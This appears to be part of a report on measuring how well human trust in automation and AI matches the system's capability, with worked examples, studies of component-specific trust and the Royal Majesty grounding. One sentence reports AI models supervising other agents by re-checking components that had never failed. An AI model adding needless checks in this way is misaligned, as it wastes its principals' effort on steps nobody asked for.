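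The two decompositions must rank the users in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared gap is 0.035 for A, 0.010 for B and 0.025 for C, and each user's Brier score is 0.1525 higher. That constant is the average of *c(1 − c)* over the four combinations, and it represents the luck in individual outcomes, which nobody can predict from the function and the weather alone. If B added 10 points to every estimate, B's score would be 0.1525, the lowest possible for someone with only that information.

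Murphy's resolution term differs slightly from what Lee and See mean by resolution. Users D and E score as well on it as B, although D's trust hardly varies and E ranks the functions wrongly. The term depends only on whether different levels of trust correspond to cases with different success rates, not on the size or direction of the differences in trust. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, meteorologists who publish a guide to judging forecasts, says that forecasts can have resolution even if they are wrong, as long as they separate one kind of outcome from another. Murphy's scheme counts the faults of D and E as miscalibration.

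The uncertainty term depends on the aid, not the user, and the forecasting researchers Yuejian Zhu and Beth Ebert stress that it is unrelated to forecast quality. It makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between systems. If an aid is right 95% of the time, someone who always puts the chance of success at 95% scores 0.0475. That is far better than B's score, but this person has shown no ability to tell good outputs from bad. Meteorologists correct for this by dividing a person's score by the score of someone who always states the overall success rate, then subtracting the result from 1. This "skill score" is 0 for A, 0.05 for C and 0.13 for B.

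Small samples inflate the resolution term. Suppose a user picked at random among four levels of trust, and the assessor recorded 100 cases with the patrol boat's aid. The success rates of the four groups would differ by chance, and the resolution term would average about 0.006, more than half the value for C, who had some knowledge of when the aid succeeds. An assessor with a few dozen cases per user should therefore use the squared gap, if the success rates are known, or pool users who seem to share the same pattern of trust.

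### Why user A is calibrated for a forecaster but not for Lee and See

User A has zero miscalibration in Murphy's decomposition but is off the diagonal in three of the four combinations in Lee and See's figure, by as much as 30 points. Both results are correct because the decomposition and the figure group the cases differently.

A forecaster groups cases by the trust the user reported. All of A's cases fall into one group, at 75% trust, and the aid was right in 75% of them. Lee and See's figure has capability on the horizontal axis, so it groups cases by what the automation can do. A's trust is 75% both where the aid succeeds 45% of the time, which is overtrust, and where it succeeds 95% of the time, which is distrust.

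*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) describes two ways to break down the same data. An assessor can group cases by forecast and look at what happened, or group them by outcome and look at what had been forecast. Expected calibration error uses the first grouping, and the AUC uses the second.

Grouping the same judgements differently can reverse the conclusion. Psychologists had found people's probability judgements underconfident in one line of research and overconfident in another. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev and colleagues (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. Judgements looked too cautious when grouped by objective probability and too extreme when grouped by stated probability. In their model, random error in people's judgements was enough to produce both effects.

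A sixth user of the aid can show how random error does this. Suppose this user's estimates are right on average at every level of capability but scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. On Lee and See's graph, the average trust lies on the diagonal. But a very high estimate is more likely than others to be one that scattered upwards. Among the cases where this user's trust is 20 points above average, capability is only about 16 points above average, because

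*20 × 350 / (350 + 100) = 15.6*

A forecaster would call this person slightly overconfident. User A has the opposite profile and is calibrated by the forecaster's definition but badly calibrated by Lee and See's.

Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with a model of the Pitten, a river in Austria. When they plotted observed flow against the model's flow, the slope was 0.96, which suggests almost unbiased forecasts. When they swapped the axes, the slope was 0.77, so the model tended to underestimate the highest flows. They considered both analyses valid, the first for ordinary forecasting and the second for judging whether the model would predict a flood if one came.

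A supervisor who wants to know whether a crew will be on guard when an automated aid is least capable should group cases by the aid's capability, as Lee and See do. Grouping by stated trust is more useful to someone who must act on another person's opinion, such as a captain who hears that the navigator is "75% sure" of the aid's course. If the navigator always says 75% and the aid is right 75% of the time overall, the captain can rely on that figure as a long-run average, but the navigator will still say 75% in fog.

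### What poor resolution costs in decisions

Suppose each user succeeds at either job 60% of the time without the aid, in any weather. Each user decides whether to use the aid before seeing what it proposes, and uses it only when their trust in it exceeds 60%.

User A's trust is always 75%, so A always uses the aid and succeeds 75% of the time. User C's lowest trust is 65%, so C always uses it too and gets the same result. C knows more than A, but the knowledge never changes what C does. User B's trust is 85%, 75% and 65% in the three combinations where the aid beats 60%, and 35% in the one where it doesn't. B therefore works alone when routing in fog and succeeds in

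*(95 + 75 + 85 + 60) / 4 = 78.75*

per cent of cases. This is the best possible result for anyone who knows only the function and the weather. In 400 cases, B would get 15 more right than A or C, all of them while routing in fog.

The other two users also reach only 75%. D uses the aid for everything, because D's 74% trust in the aid's fog routing is above the threshold. E never uses the aid in fog, which gains 15 points on routing but loses 15 on detection.

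The size of B's advantage depends on how good the user is without the aid. The next table shows the same calculation for users of different skill levels.

| Success rate alone (%) | User A (%) | User B (%) | User C (%) | Best possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 73.75 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 75 | 76.25 | 75 | 76.25 |
| 60 | 75 | 78.75 | 75 | 78.75 |
| 70 | 75 | 80 | 77.5 | 81.25 |
| 80 | 80 | 83.75 | 82.5 | 85 |
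| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 91.25 |

B does best in four of the six rows, ties in one and does worst in the first. In that row, a person working alone succeeds only 40% of the time and should use the aid for everything, even routing in fog. But B's trust in the aid for routing in fog is 35%, so B works alone in those cases and loses 5 points.

The first row shows the benefit of calibration in the forecaster's sense. A and C never do worse than the better of two simple policies, always using the aid or never using it. This is because the aid's average success rate at each level of trust they state equals that level, so acting on their trust can't lower their overall results. B has no such guarantee. But A's trust can only lead A to use the aid for everything or for nothing, so it could not have led A to take over only in fog.

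The table also helps explain why it is reasonable to square the gap. An error in trust costs nothing unless the user's own success rate falls between trust and capability. If trust is 35% and capability is 45%, only users whose own rate is between those figures make the wrong choice, and they lose 5 points on average. If the user's own rate were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the expected loss would be

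*0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005*

or half the squared gap. A gap twice as wide would catch twice as many users and cost each of them twice as much on average. Over all four combinations, the expected loss is 1.75 points for A, 1.25 for C and 0.5 for B. These figures are small because most users of most aids face easy choices, where the aid is clearly better or clearly worse. The losses are concentrated among people whose own skill is close to the aid's.

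All of this assumes that a wrong course is as bad as a missed vessel and that working alone takes no extra effort. Without those assumptions, setting a benchmark for the best reliance is a problem for decision theory.

### When resolution does not matter, and when bias does

Resolution is worth nothing if capability never varies. Suppose a software update brought the aid to 75% in all four combinations and the users did not change their minds. With *s_c* equal to zero, the identity becomes

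*mean squared gap = (T̄ − c̄)² + s_T²*

so any variation in trust is now an error. User A, whose trust is flat, would have a mean squared gap of zero. C's would be 100, and B's would be 450. With a success rate of 60% alone, A and C would succeed 75% of the time, while B would still refuse to use the aid for routing in fog and would succeed only 71.25% of the time. The average is then the only thing to get right.

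When a system's capability varies little, flat trust can't hide much error. If trust is flat and right on average, the mean squared gap between trust and capability equals the variance of capability. That variance is 350 for the patrol boat's aid but only 31 for the aid in Merritt and colleagues' X-ray task, whose reliability ran from 80% to 95%. An assessor can therefore use the variation in a system's performance to put an upper limit on the error flat trust could hide, before asking users anything.

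A large enough bias can also cancel the benefit of good resolution by moving trust across the user's threshold for relying on the aid. B underestimates the aid by 10 points but makes no wrong choices when the success rate for working alone is 60%. The next table shows what would happen if B underestimated the aid by more.

| Underestimate (points) | Where B would use the aid | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
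| Less than 15 | Everywhere except routing in fog | 78.75 |
| 15 to 24 | Both functions in clear weather | 75 |
| 25 to 34 | Detection in clear weather | 68.75 |
| 35 or more | Nowhere | 60 |

The slope is 1 and the AUC is 0.77 in every row, so the assessor could not tell from either measure that B had stopped using a good aid. Overestimating the aid does less harm here than underestimating it, because the aid is better than the user in most conditions. If B overestimated it by more than 15 points, B would use it for everything and succeed 75% of the time, like A. With a weaker aid, overestimating it would do more harm than underestimating it.

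The 15-point margin is the distance from the user's own success rate of 60% to the aid's nearest capabilities, 45% and 75%. A user with a 74% success rate would start to make mistakes about when to rely on the aid if they underestimated it by a single point, though at first these mistakes would barely lower their overall success rate.

Bias is still the easier fault to correct. Zhu and Ebert point out that a forecaster can always repair miscalibration afterwards by adjusting the stated probabilities to match the record, but no such adjustment improves resolution. Anyone who knows B's record can add 10 points to B's estimates and get the right answer in every combination. No rule can make A's 75% more useful, because A gives the same estimate in fog as in clear weather.

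### A calibrated confidence signal that separates answers poorly

A language model can attach a confidence to each answer, and a user whose trust matched that confidence exactly would have the same calibration and resolution as the model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the simplest example of confidence that is calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones: a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer.

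*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence in small open models from the Qwen2.5 family answering factual questions and mathematics problems. The first was verbal confidence, a label from "certain" to "no idea" that the model chose and the researchers converted to a probability. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity before it answers. The third was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. All three were available for 842 test items, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

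| Source of confidence | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest expected calibration error and the worst Brier score. Agreement had the highest calibration error, twice the resolution of verbal confidence, and the best Brier score. Anyone who chose a signal by calibration error alone would have picked the least informative one. (Murphy's terms do not quite add up to the Brier scores here, because the researchers had to put answers with slightly different confidence into the same group.)

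Like user A, verbal confidence looked good because it stayed close to the overall success rate. After the researchers calibrated it, it never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. When they instead asked the models for a number from 0 to 100, nearly nine in ten answers were 90 or higher, so the moderate figures come largely from the conversion and the calibration. This fits Zhu and Ebert's point that statistical correction can repair the level of a forecast but cannot add information to it.

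These were small models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures are little evidence about the leading systems of 2026. But the pattern does not depend on the models being weak. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people's confidence in GPT-4o mini was also nearly as well calibrated as the model's own, but much worse at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers.

Good calibration is especially easy to achieve when the problem being predicted is rare. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied language models that name the former holder of a post, such as a past chief executive, even though they can name the current one if the question includes a date. This happened in 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could recover the newer name. They trained a detector to spot such questions in advance, but its AUC was only 0.47 to 0.66, which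 is close to guessing. They treated the detector as a failure and did not rely on it for their main results. Good calibration would not have shown that such a detector worked, because one that reports a 7% risk for every question is well calibrated if the problem occurs 7% of the time.

Published AUC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*. Even at 0.85, a model in the paper's simulated example would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. This loss becomes negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95. The paper therefore advises researchers to plot how many correct answers are withheld at each error rate, rather than rely on calibration error or AUC alone.

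### Checking a reported average

Suppose a vendor or a study reports that mean trust and mean reliability are both 75%, and concludes that users are well calibrated. An assessor can test that conclusion by asking for the spread of the trust and reliability values, and then for a breakdown of both.

The assessor first needs to know how much the automation's capability varies across functions and conditions. If it varies by only a few points, the average may be all that matters. If it varies widely, the assessor also needs to know how much each person's trust varies across the same functions and conditions. Published standard deviations often describe how much people differ from one another instead. These can be large even when no one's trust varies across functions and conditions, because some people trust everything a lot and others trust everything a little.

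With both averages and both spreads, the identity sets limits on the mean squared gap even when nobody has reported the correlation:

*(T̄ − c̄)² + (s_T − s_c)² ≤ mean squared gap ≤ (T̄ − c̄)² + (s_T + s_c)²*

For user A, both limits are 350, so the spreads alone show the problem. For user C, the limits are 76 and 824, so the spreads can't show whether there is a problem. Trust that varies by a plausible amount may still vary with the wrong things, and only a breakdown of the data can show whether it does.

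The breakdown should list trust and success rate side by side for each function in each condition, with the number of cases in each. The forecast verification guide from the WWRP/WGNE working group warns that pooling data can hide variation in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. For the patrol boat, those would be days without fog. The guide also warns against dividing the data so finely that each part has too few cases for a reliable result.

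A breakdown by level of stated trust can't replace one by function and weather. User A always reports 75% trust, so the first breakdown would have a single row, with a success rate of 75%. The second would include a row for routing in fog, where trust is still 75% but the success rate is 45%.

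## Measuring whether trust is specific to each function

User C's trust in the patrol boat's aid rises with capability at a slope of only 0.29, yet C is exactly right about how much better detection works than routing. The slope is low because it also reflects the effect of fog, which C ignores. An assessor therefore has to compare the functions directly to find out whether people trust each one on its own record.

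### An index of functional specificity

Let *T₁* and *T₂* be a person's trust in two functions, and *c₁* and *c₂* the functions' capabilities, all averaged over the same mix of conditions. Then

*index = (T₁ − T₂) / (c₁ − c₂)*

An index of 1 means trust differs between the functions by as much as capability does. An index of 0 means the person trusts both equally, and a negative index means the person trusts the weaker one more.

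Detection succeeds 85% of the time and routing 65%, averaged over clear weather and fog. This 20-point difference narrows to 10 points in clear weather and widens to 30 in fog.

| User | Trust in detection (%) | Trust in routing (%) | Index | Index in clear weather | Index in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 85 | 65 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | 82 | 78 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
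| E | 45 | 65 | −1 | −2 | −0.67 |

Users B and C both score 1, but only B is right in each kind of weather. C always puts detection 20 points ahead, which is too much in clear weather and too little in fog. An assessor should therefore calculate the index separately for each condition when a change in conditions degrades some functions more than others.

Like the slope, the index needs trust and capability in the same units and ignores the general level of trust. It is also erratic when the functions are nearly equal. If they differ by 2 points, a slip of 5 points in one trust rating changes the index by 2.5. For ratings that scatter independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is

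*10 × √(2/n) / (c₁ − c₂)*

where *n* is the number of ratings of each function. A standard error of 0.2 takes about 13 ratings per function when capability differs by 20 points, but only three or four when it differs by 40.

### Changing one component and holding the rest fixed

People may trust one function more than another for reasons unrelated to capability, such as familiarity. Experimenters therefore lower the reliability of one function, hold the others fixed, and measure trust and reliance for each. They also need a comparison group for whom every function stays reliable, because trust in a reliable function can change with practice alone.

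This design also measures spillover, the change in trust in an unchanged component beyond any change in the comparison group. When a faulty component lowers trust in a sound one, researchers call this a "pull-down" effect.

An index of 1 doesn't rule out spillover. Suppose a fault lowers routing's average success rate from 65% to 45%, while detection stays at 85%. Two crews start with the right level of trust in each. The first lowers its trust in routing to 45% and leaves detection at 85%. The second lowers routing to 25% and detection to 65%. Both crews now trust detection 40 points more than routing, so both have an index of 1, but the second has lost 20 points of trust in detection, which still works as well as before.

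An assessor should measure reliance for each component as well, for example by recording how often people use it or check its output.

### From a process plant to eight gauges

The earliest experiments on whether trust is specific to each function used simulated process plants. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments in which operators supervised automatic components and could take over by hand. Distrust in one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent component in the same system or to other systems.

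FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, to repeat *Trust in automation. Part II*, and marks it as failed. The two studies reportedly disagreed about which qualities of a machine best predict trust and how often people choose automatic control, so the replication leaves the finding about spread between functions largely untested.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes similar evidence from John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of the plant's three subsystems sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. Trust in one subsystem could change without a change in trust in the others.

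Later experiments with aircraft gauges gave the opposite result. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the participants also had to keep up with a tracking task. They seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability for the whole system. The aids in this line of work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

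When there were only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids, and removed the tracking task. They still found system-wide trust. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

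Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in 2013. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) describes the same design, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid gave false alarms for some participants and missed real failures for others. Both kinds of error affected how people treated the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect, making people less willing to act on the other aids' alarms and less willing to leave a gauge unchecked when its aid was silent.

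"System-wide trust" covers two different patterns in this work. In the first, people average the components' records, as Keller and Rice's participants seemed to do. In the second, people tell the components apart but still trust the sound ones less than they would have without the fault. The errors that averaging produces depend on the number of components. With one perfect aid and one 70% aid, the average is 85%, so a person who averages distrusts the good aid by 15 points and overtrusts the bad one by 15. With seven perfect aids and one 70% aid, the average is

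*(7 × 100 + 70) / 8 = 96.25*

The person now undertrusts the good aids by only 4 points but overtrusts the bad one by 26. The index is 0 in both cases. Anyone assessing a system with many components should therefore check trust in the faulty one especially carefully, even though most research on system-wide trust has focused on the sound ones.

### Four drones and a target recogniser

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reported an experiment in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and software labelled each target as friend or enemy. The students could accept the label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds.

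For some students, all four drones were always right. For the others, the first drone was right 70% of the time and the remaining three were always right. In half of the conditions, the researchers also told students each drone's accuracy in advance and gave them feedback after every response.

Students who had a faulty drone and no information trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. With information, their trust ratings followed the drones' actual reliability more closely, but their performance was only slightly better and still showed signs of a pull-down effect. Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not be enough to prevent system-wide trust.

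The uninformed students' equal ratings are hard to interpret. These students had no feedback, so they could discover an error only by opening a photograph and disagreeing with the software. A student who accepted most labels without opening the photographs would have had little evidence about which drone was at fault, so equal trust in all four could come from ignorance rather than reluctance to distinguish between them.

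The informed students are a better test, since they knew that three drones were perfect. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) gives more detail about such students, probably from the same experiment. When one drone was inaccurate, informed participants rated the perfect drones as less trustworthy, were more likely to check the software's labels, spent longer checking them and were less accurate.

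This is consistent with Shaw's finding that information separated the ratings. Information can widen the gap between trust in the faulty drone and trust in the others, which raises the index, and still leave some spillover to the others. Together, the two reports suggest that people can learn which component is bad without fully restoring their trust in the good ones.

More recent studies have found spillover in other arrangements of robots. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Drone reliabilities included 60% and 90%, and errors were either false alarms or misses. When one drone had low reliability, people trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less.

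*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) examined trust in groups of robots that coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours. As more robots degraded, people were less willing to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it found. This is a weaker test of specificity than the drone experiments, because people normally use a swarm as a unit and don't decide separately whether to rely on each robot.

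Spillover also occurs when AI models supervise one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), Opus and Sonnet models responded to an unreliable component by re-checking other components broadly, and some models increased their checks on components that had never failed. These results concern the models' checking behaviour and are not evidence about human attitudes, but in both cases one bad component can lead to extra checks throughout a system.

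### Four voices in a smart home

Lopez and colleagues tried to prevent system-wide trust by making components seem like separate individuals. Their 82 participants, all students, set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant that controlled every room, while the rest had a separate assistant for each room, each with a different name and voice.

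The automation worked perfectly in all four rooms for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room's lights went wrong 40% of the time, while the other rooms had no errors. After each block, participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100. The question defined trust as believing in the automation's accuracy, so comparing the ratings with success rates is more reasonable here than for most questionnaires.

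| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms (mean) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of the living room's automation (% of trials) | 35 | 28 | 35 | 22 |
| Use of the other rooms' automation (mean, % of trials) | 34 | 51 | 36 | 35 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, it fell for the living room but rose by about 19 points for the three rooms that still worked. Lopez and colleagues took any change in trust in those three rooms as a sign of system-wide trust, and concluded that separate voices had made trust more specific to each component.

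The index gives a different impression. Capability differed by 40 points between the living room and the others in the second block, so for one voice the index is

*(65.2 − 20.9) / 40 = 1.1*

and for four voices it is

*(42.0 − 23.8) / 40 = 0.46*

The group with one voice distinguished the faulty room from the reliable ones more clearly than the group with four voices did, and by almost exactly the right amount. Its trust in the reliable rooms was also closer to their true success rate of 100%. The four-voice group's trust in those rooms stayed steady but was far too low.

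Lopez and colleagues considered whether the one-voice group had simply become better calibrated, but thought this less likely because trust in the reliable rooms changed while those rooms' reliability did not. But people may revise their trust in an unchanging component as they gain experience of it. Participants heard an assistant's report on a room only when they had delegated that room, which they did in about a third of the first 12 trials, so their first ratings were based on about four successes per room.

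This doesn't explain why trust rose with one voice but not with four. The living room's failures may have made the other rooms look better by contrast. Lopez and colleagues say an earlier study by Ross found this effect with pairs of aids. Their own experiment had no comparison group in which all four rooms stayed reliable, so it can't settle whether contrast explains the rise.

The number of voices also did not significantly affect how often people used the automation. Average use of the reliable rooms rose from 34% to 51% of trials with one voice but stayed at about 35% with four, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. Use was also a poor guide to trust in this task, because setting the lights by hand was easy and participants were very confident that they could do it.

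The result is some evidence that separate voices can keep one component's failures from changing trust in the others, but not that they make trust more appropriate. A designer who wanted an index near 1 would have more reason to choose the single voice.

### One AI system with several kinds of task

A general-purpose AI assistant has no visible components, but its capability may vary greatly between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people treat such tasks separately. Each of 240 Americans used a simulated assistant for three tasks, in varied orders: checking grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), planning travel (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). Participants estimated its accuracy before each task and after each of the task's ten trials.

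People carried some of their expectations from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. So someone who left one task expecting 80% accuracy would begin the next about 12 to 16 points above someone who left it expecting 40%. The statistical model allowed for people who give high estimates in general, but each person changed tasks only twice, so some of this apparent carry-over may reflect lasting differences in optimism between people.

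The carry-over was partial, so these users' trust fell between system-wide and component-specific. This matters for behaviour because participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the main influence on whether they delegated. However, the tasks were short and people adjusted their estimates only about half as fast as they should have according to probability theory, so they may not have had time to correct a poor starting estimate.

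Other evidence compares trust across topics. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations in which they needed guidance. The students used a slider to show whether they preferred an AI system or a human adviser. They leaned towards AI on factual questions and towards people on social ones.

The researchers also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it is strong enough to decide. The mean rate of gathering was −1.26 for factual situations and 0.70 for social ones, where a negative rate favours AI, and the starting point was close to neutral. The students therefore seem to have chosen an adviser based on the kind of question rather than a fixed preference.

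This shows that people can trust AI differently in different domains before they have any record of its performance. The situations were imaginary and nobody scored the advice, so we can't tell whether the difference is right. Each answer also compared an AI system with a person, so a student who preferred a friend's advice about a quarrel may have trusted the friend highly without particularly doubting the AI system.

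Distrust can also spread between separate AI systems. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others on a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a finding by Longoni and colleagues that an AI system's failure affected people's opinions of other AI systems more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people. An assessor who tests an aid soon after a well-publicised failure of a different product may therefore find low trust in every function, even though the aid did nothing to cause it.

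### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the conflict between the plant and gauge experiments is that the gauges and their aids looked alike and did the same job, so people had little reason to judge each one separately. But Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kluck and others gave half the participants four similar drones and the other half four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust, so a different look is not enough to make trust specific. Participants may have seen even the different-looking drones as four examples of one product.

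People's beliefs about the cause of a failure may matter more. In Pop and colleagues' luggage-screening experiment, people's explanations of an aid's errors affected how much their trust changed. Someone who blames a false alarm on a worn sensor has little reason to doubt the other gauges, but someone who blames the software may doubt them all. This would fit Muir and Moray's result, since two functions of one component are more likely to share a fault than two independent components. The explanation remains largely untested because experiments on multiple components usually did not both vary the cause of the failure and tell participants what it was.

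Workload is a third possible explanation. Tracking each component separately takes attention, and Keller and Rice's participants had to fly a drone at the same time. Lopez and colleagues suggest that time pressure and secondary tasks leave people little freedom to decide how to use each component, which could push them towards a single policy for the whole system. However, Rice and Geels found system-wide trust without a second task.

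Spillover occurs even when people only imagine using the automation. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Participants then rated their trust in the masks' automation, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen. A second study asked 120 people about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full. In both studies, the fault lowered trust in devices that had not failed.

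People who said they felt more negative when automated devices failed lost more trust in the devices that still worked. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the first study and 18% in the second. None of the other characteristics that Rice and colleagues tested, such as age, gender and familiarity with automation, improved the prediction. Their method picks the best predictors from a long list, which can exaggerate a link, but the same link appeared in both studies.

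Experience may explain more than workload does. Lopez and colleagues found only three studies of multiple components that ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray. All three were among the few studies to find component-specific trust. Most of the others lasted a single session. With more time, people see enough successes and failures to tell the components apart. However, the longer studies also used different tasks from the gauge experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

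Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify their results. Several count any effect on a working component as system-wide trust. They would therefore put a person who loses 40 points of trust in the faulty component and 2 points in the others in the same category as a person who loses 20 points in everything. Reporting the index and the spillover for each component would distinguish the first person, whose trust is close to component-specific, from the second, whose trust is far from it.

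### When one failure is evidence about the rest

System-wide trust can be appropriate, because components often share hardware, software, a maker or a maintenance crew, and a failure in one may be a reason to doubt the others. For example, a passenger whose oxygen mask drops by accident has learned something about how well the airline maintains its aircraft. Shaw similarly suggests that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the components actually differ.

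A small calculation shows how much trust one failure can justify losing. Suppose a maker's product line is either sound, with components that work 95% of the time, or poor, with components that work 60% of the time. A user thinks there is an 80% chance that it is sound, and so expects any component to work

*0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88*

or 88% of the time. Then the first component fails. Failure is eight times as likely if the line is poor (40% against 5%), so the odds that it is poor rise from 1 in 5 to 2 in 3. The user should now expect a second component from the same line to work

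*(1/3) × 0.95 + (2/3) × 0.60 = 0.72*

or 72% of the time, although it has not made a single error. If the components had nothing in common, the right figure would still be 88%. If the user thought there was an even chance that they shared their quality, it would be 80%.

This defence applies mainly to components with a short record. If the second component then worked ten times in a row, the user should expect it to work about 94% of the time, which is higher than before the failure. And if one component keeps failing while its neighbour never does, that suggests they don't share a fault. The defence therefore fits the flight and rental-car scenarios, where people had no record of the other devices, better than it fits the informed drone supervisors, who knew that three of their drones were perfect.

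It also casts doubt on the benchmark Biswas and colleagues used. They treated a complete reset between tasks as the rational response, but their participants used the same assistant throughout. Someone who thinks an assistant's skill at one task is weak evidence of its skill at another should carry over part of an earlier estimate. Whether 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely real assistants' performance on such tasks is related.

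System-wide caution can also have practical reasons. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. If one subsystem becomes unreliable, an operator is right to stop using all of them, even while fully trusting the rest. An assessor who recorded only reliance would mistake that caution for a lack of specificity in the operator's trust.

An assessor can separate justified from unjustified spillover by including two sound components in the test, one that shares hardware or software with the faulty component and one that does not. Users should know about the connection, since they can't act on it otherwise. Losing some trust in the connected component is reasonable until it has its own record. Losing as much trust in the unconnected one suggests that the user is treating the system as a unit. Muir and Moray's operators would have passed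 this test, because their distrust spread within a component but not beyond it.

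## Measuring whether trust follows changes over time and between situations

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed alone. The autopilot used these estimates as if they were GPS positions, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted more than 17 miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket Island the next evening. No one died or was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The times in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) show that the officers followed faulty positions for more than 33 hours, rather than the 24 hours that Lee and See mention.

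The signs of the fault were easy to miss. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) describes a one-second alarm and the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's screen, in a chart room behind the bridge console. Officers copied positions from that screen every hour without noticing the letters. Another alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both positions now came from the same heading and speed sensors, so they always agreed. Earlier signal losses had usually set off this alarm and made the radar map jump, so the officers probably assumed the GPS was working when the alarm stayed silent. On the last evening, the second officer did nothing when lookouts reported red lights. He later told the captain he had seen an expected buoy, although he had not, and again did nothing when lookouts reported blue and white water ahead.

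Nobody measured the officers' trust, but their testimony suggested that they considered the GPS better than the ship's other instruments. The NTSB concluded that they may have thought they did not need a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. Their trust matched the GPS's long-run capability rather than its capability on that voyage. Lee and See call this low temporal specificity.

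The officers could have lowered their trust in the GPS in response to its record or to a change in its situation. Its record looked perfect to them because every hourly position fell on the planned track. To discover the errors, they would have had to compare the GPS regularly with an independent source, such as the ship's Loran-C radio receiver, which showed the correct position at the place where the ship ran aground. The letters on the screen marked a change of situation, and an officer who understood them could have stopped trusting the GPS before seeing any error. An assessor therefore needs to test each kind of adjustment separately.

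### Repeated ratings and lag

To test whether trust follows changes in the automation's reliability, researchers vary that reliability during a session and repeatedly ask users to rate their trust, usually with a single slider question. As in tests of functional specificity, they also need a comparison group whose automation stays the same.

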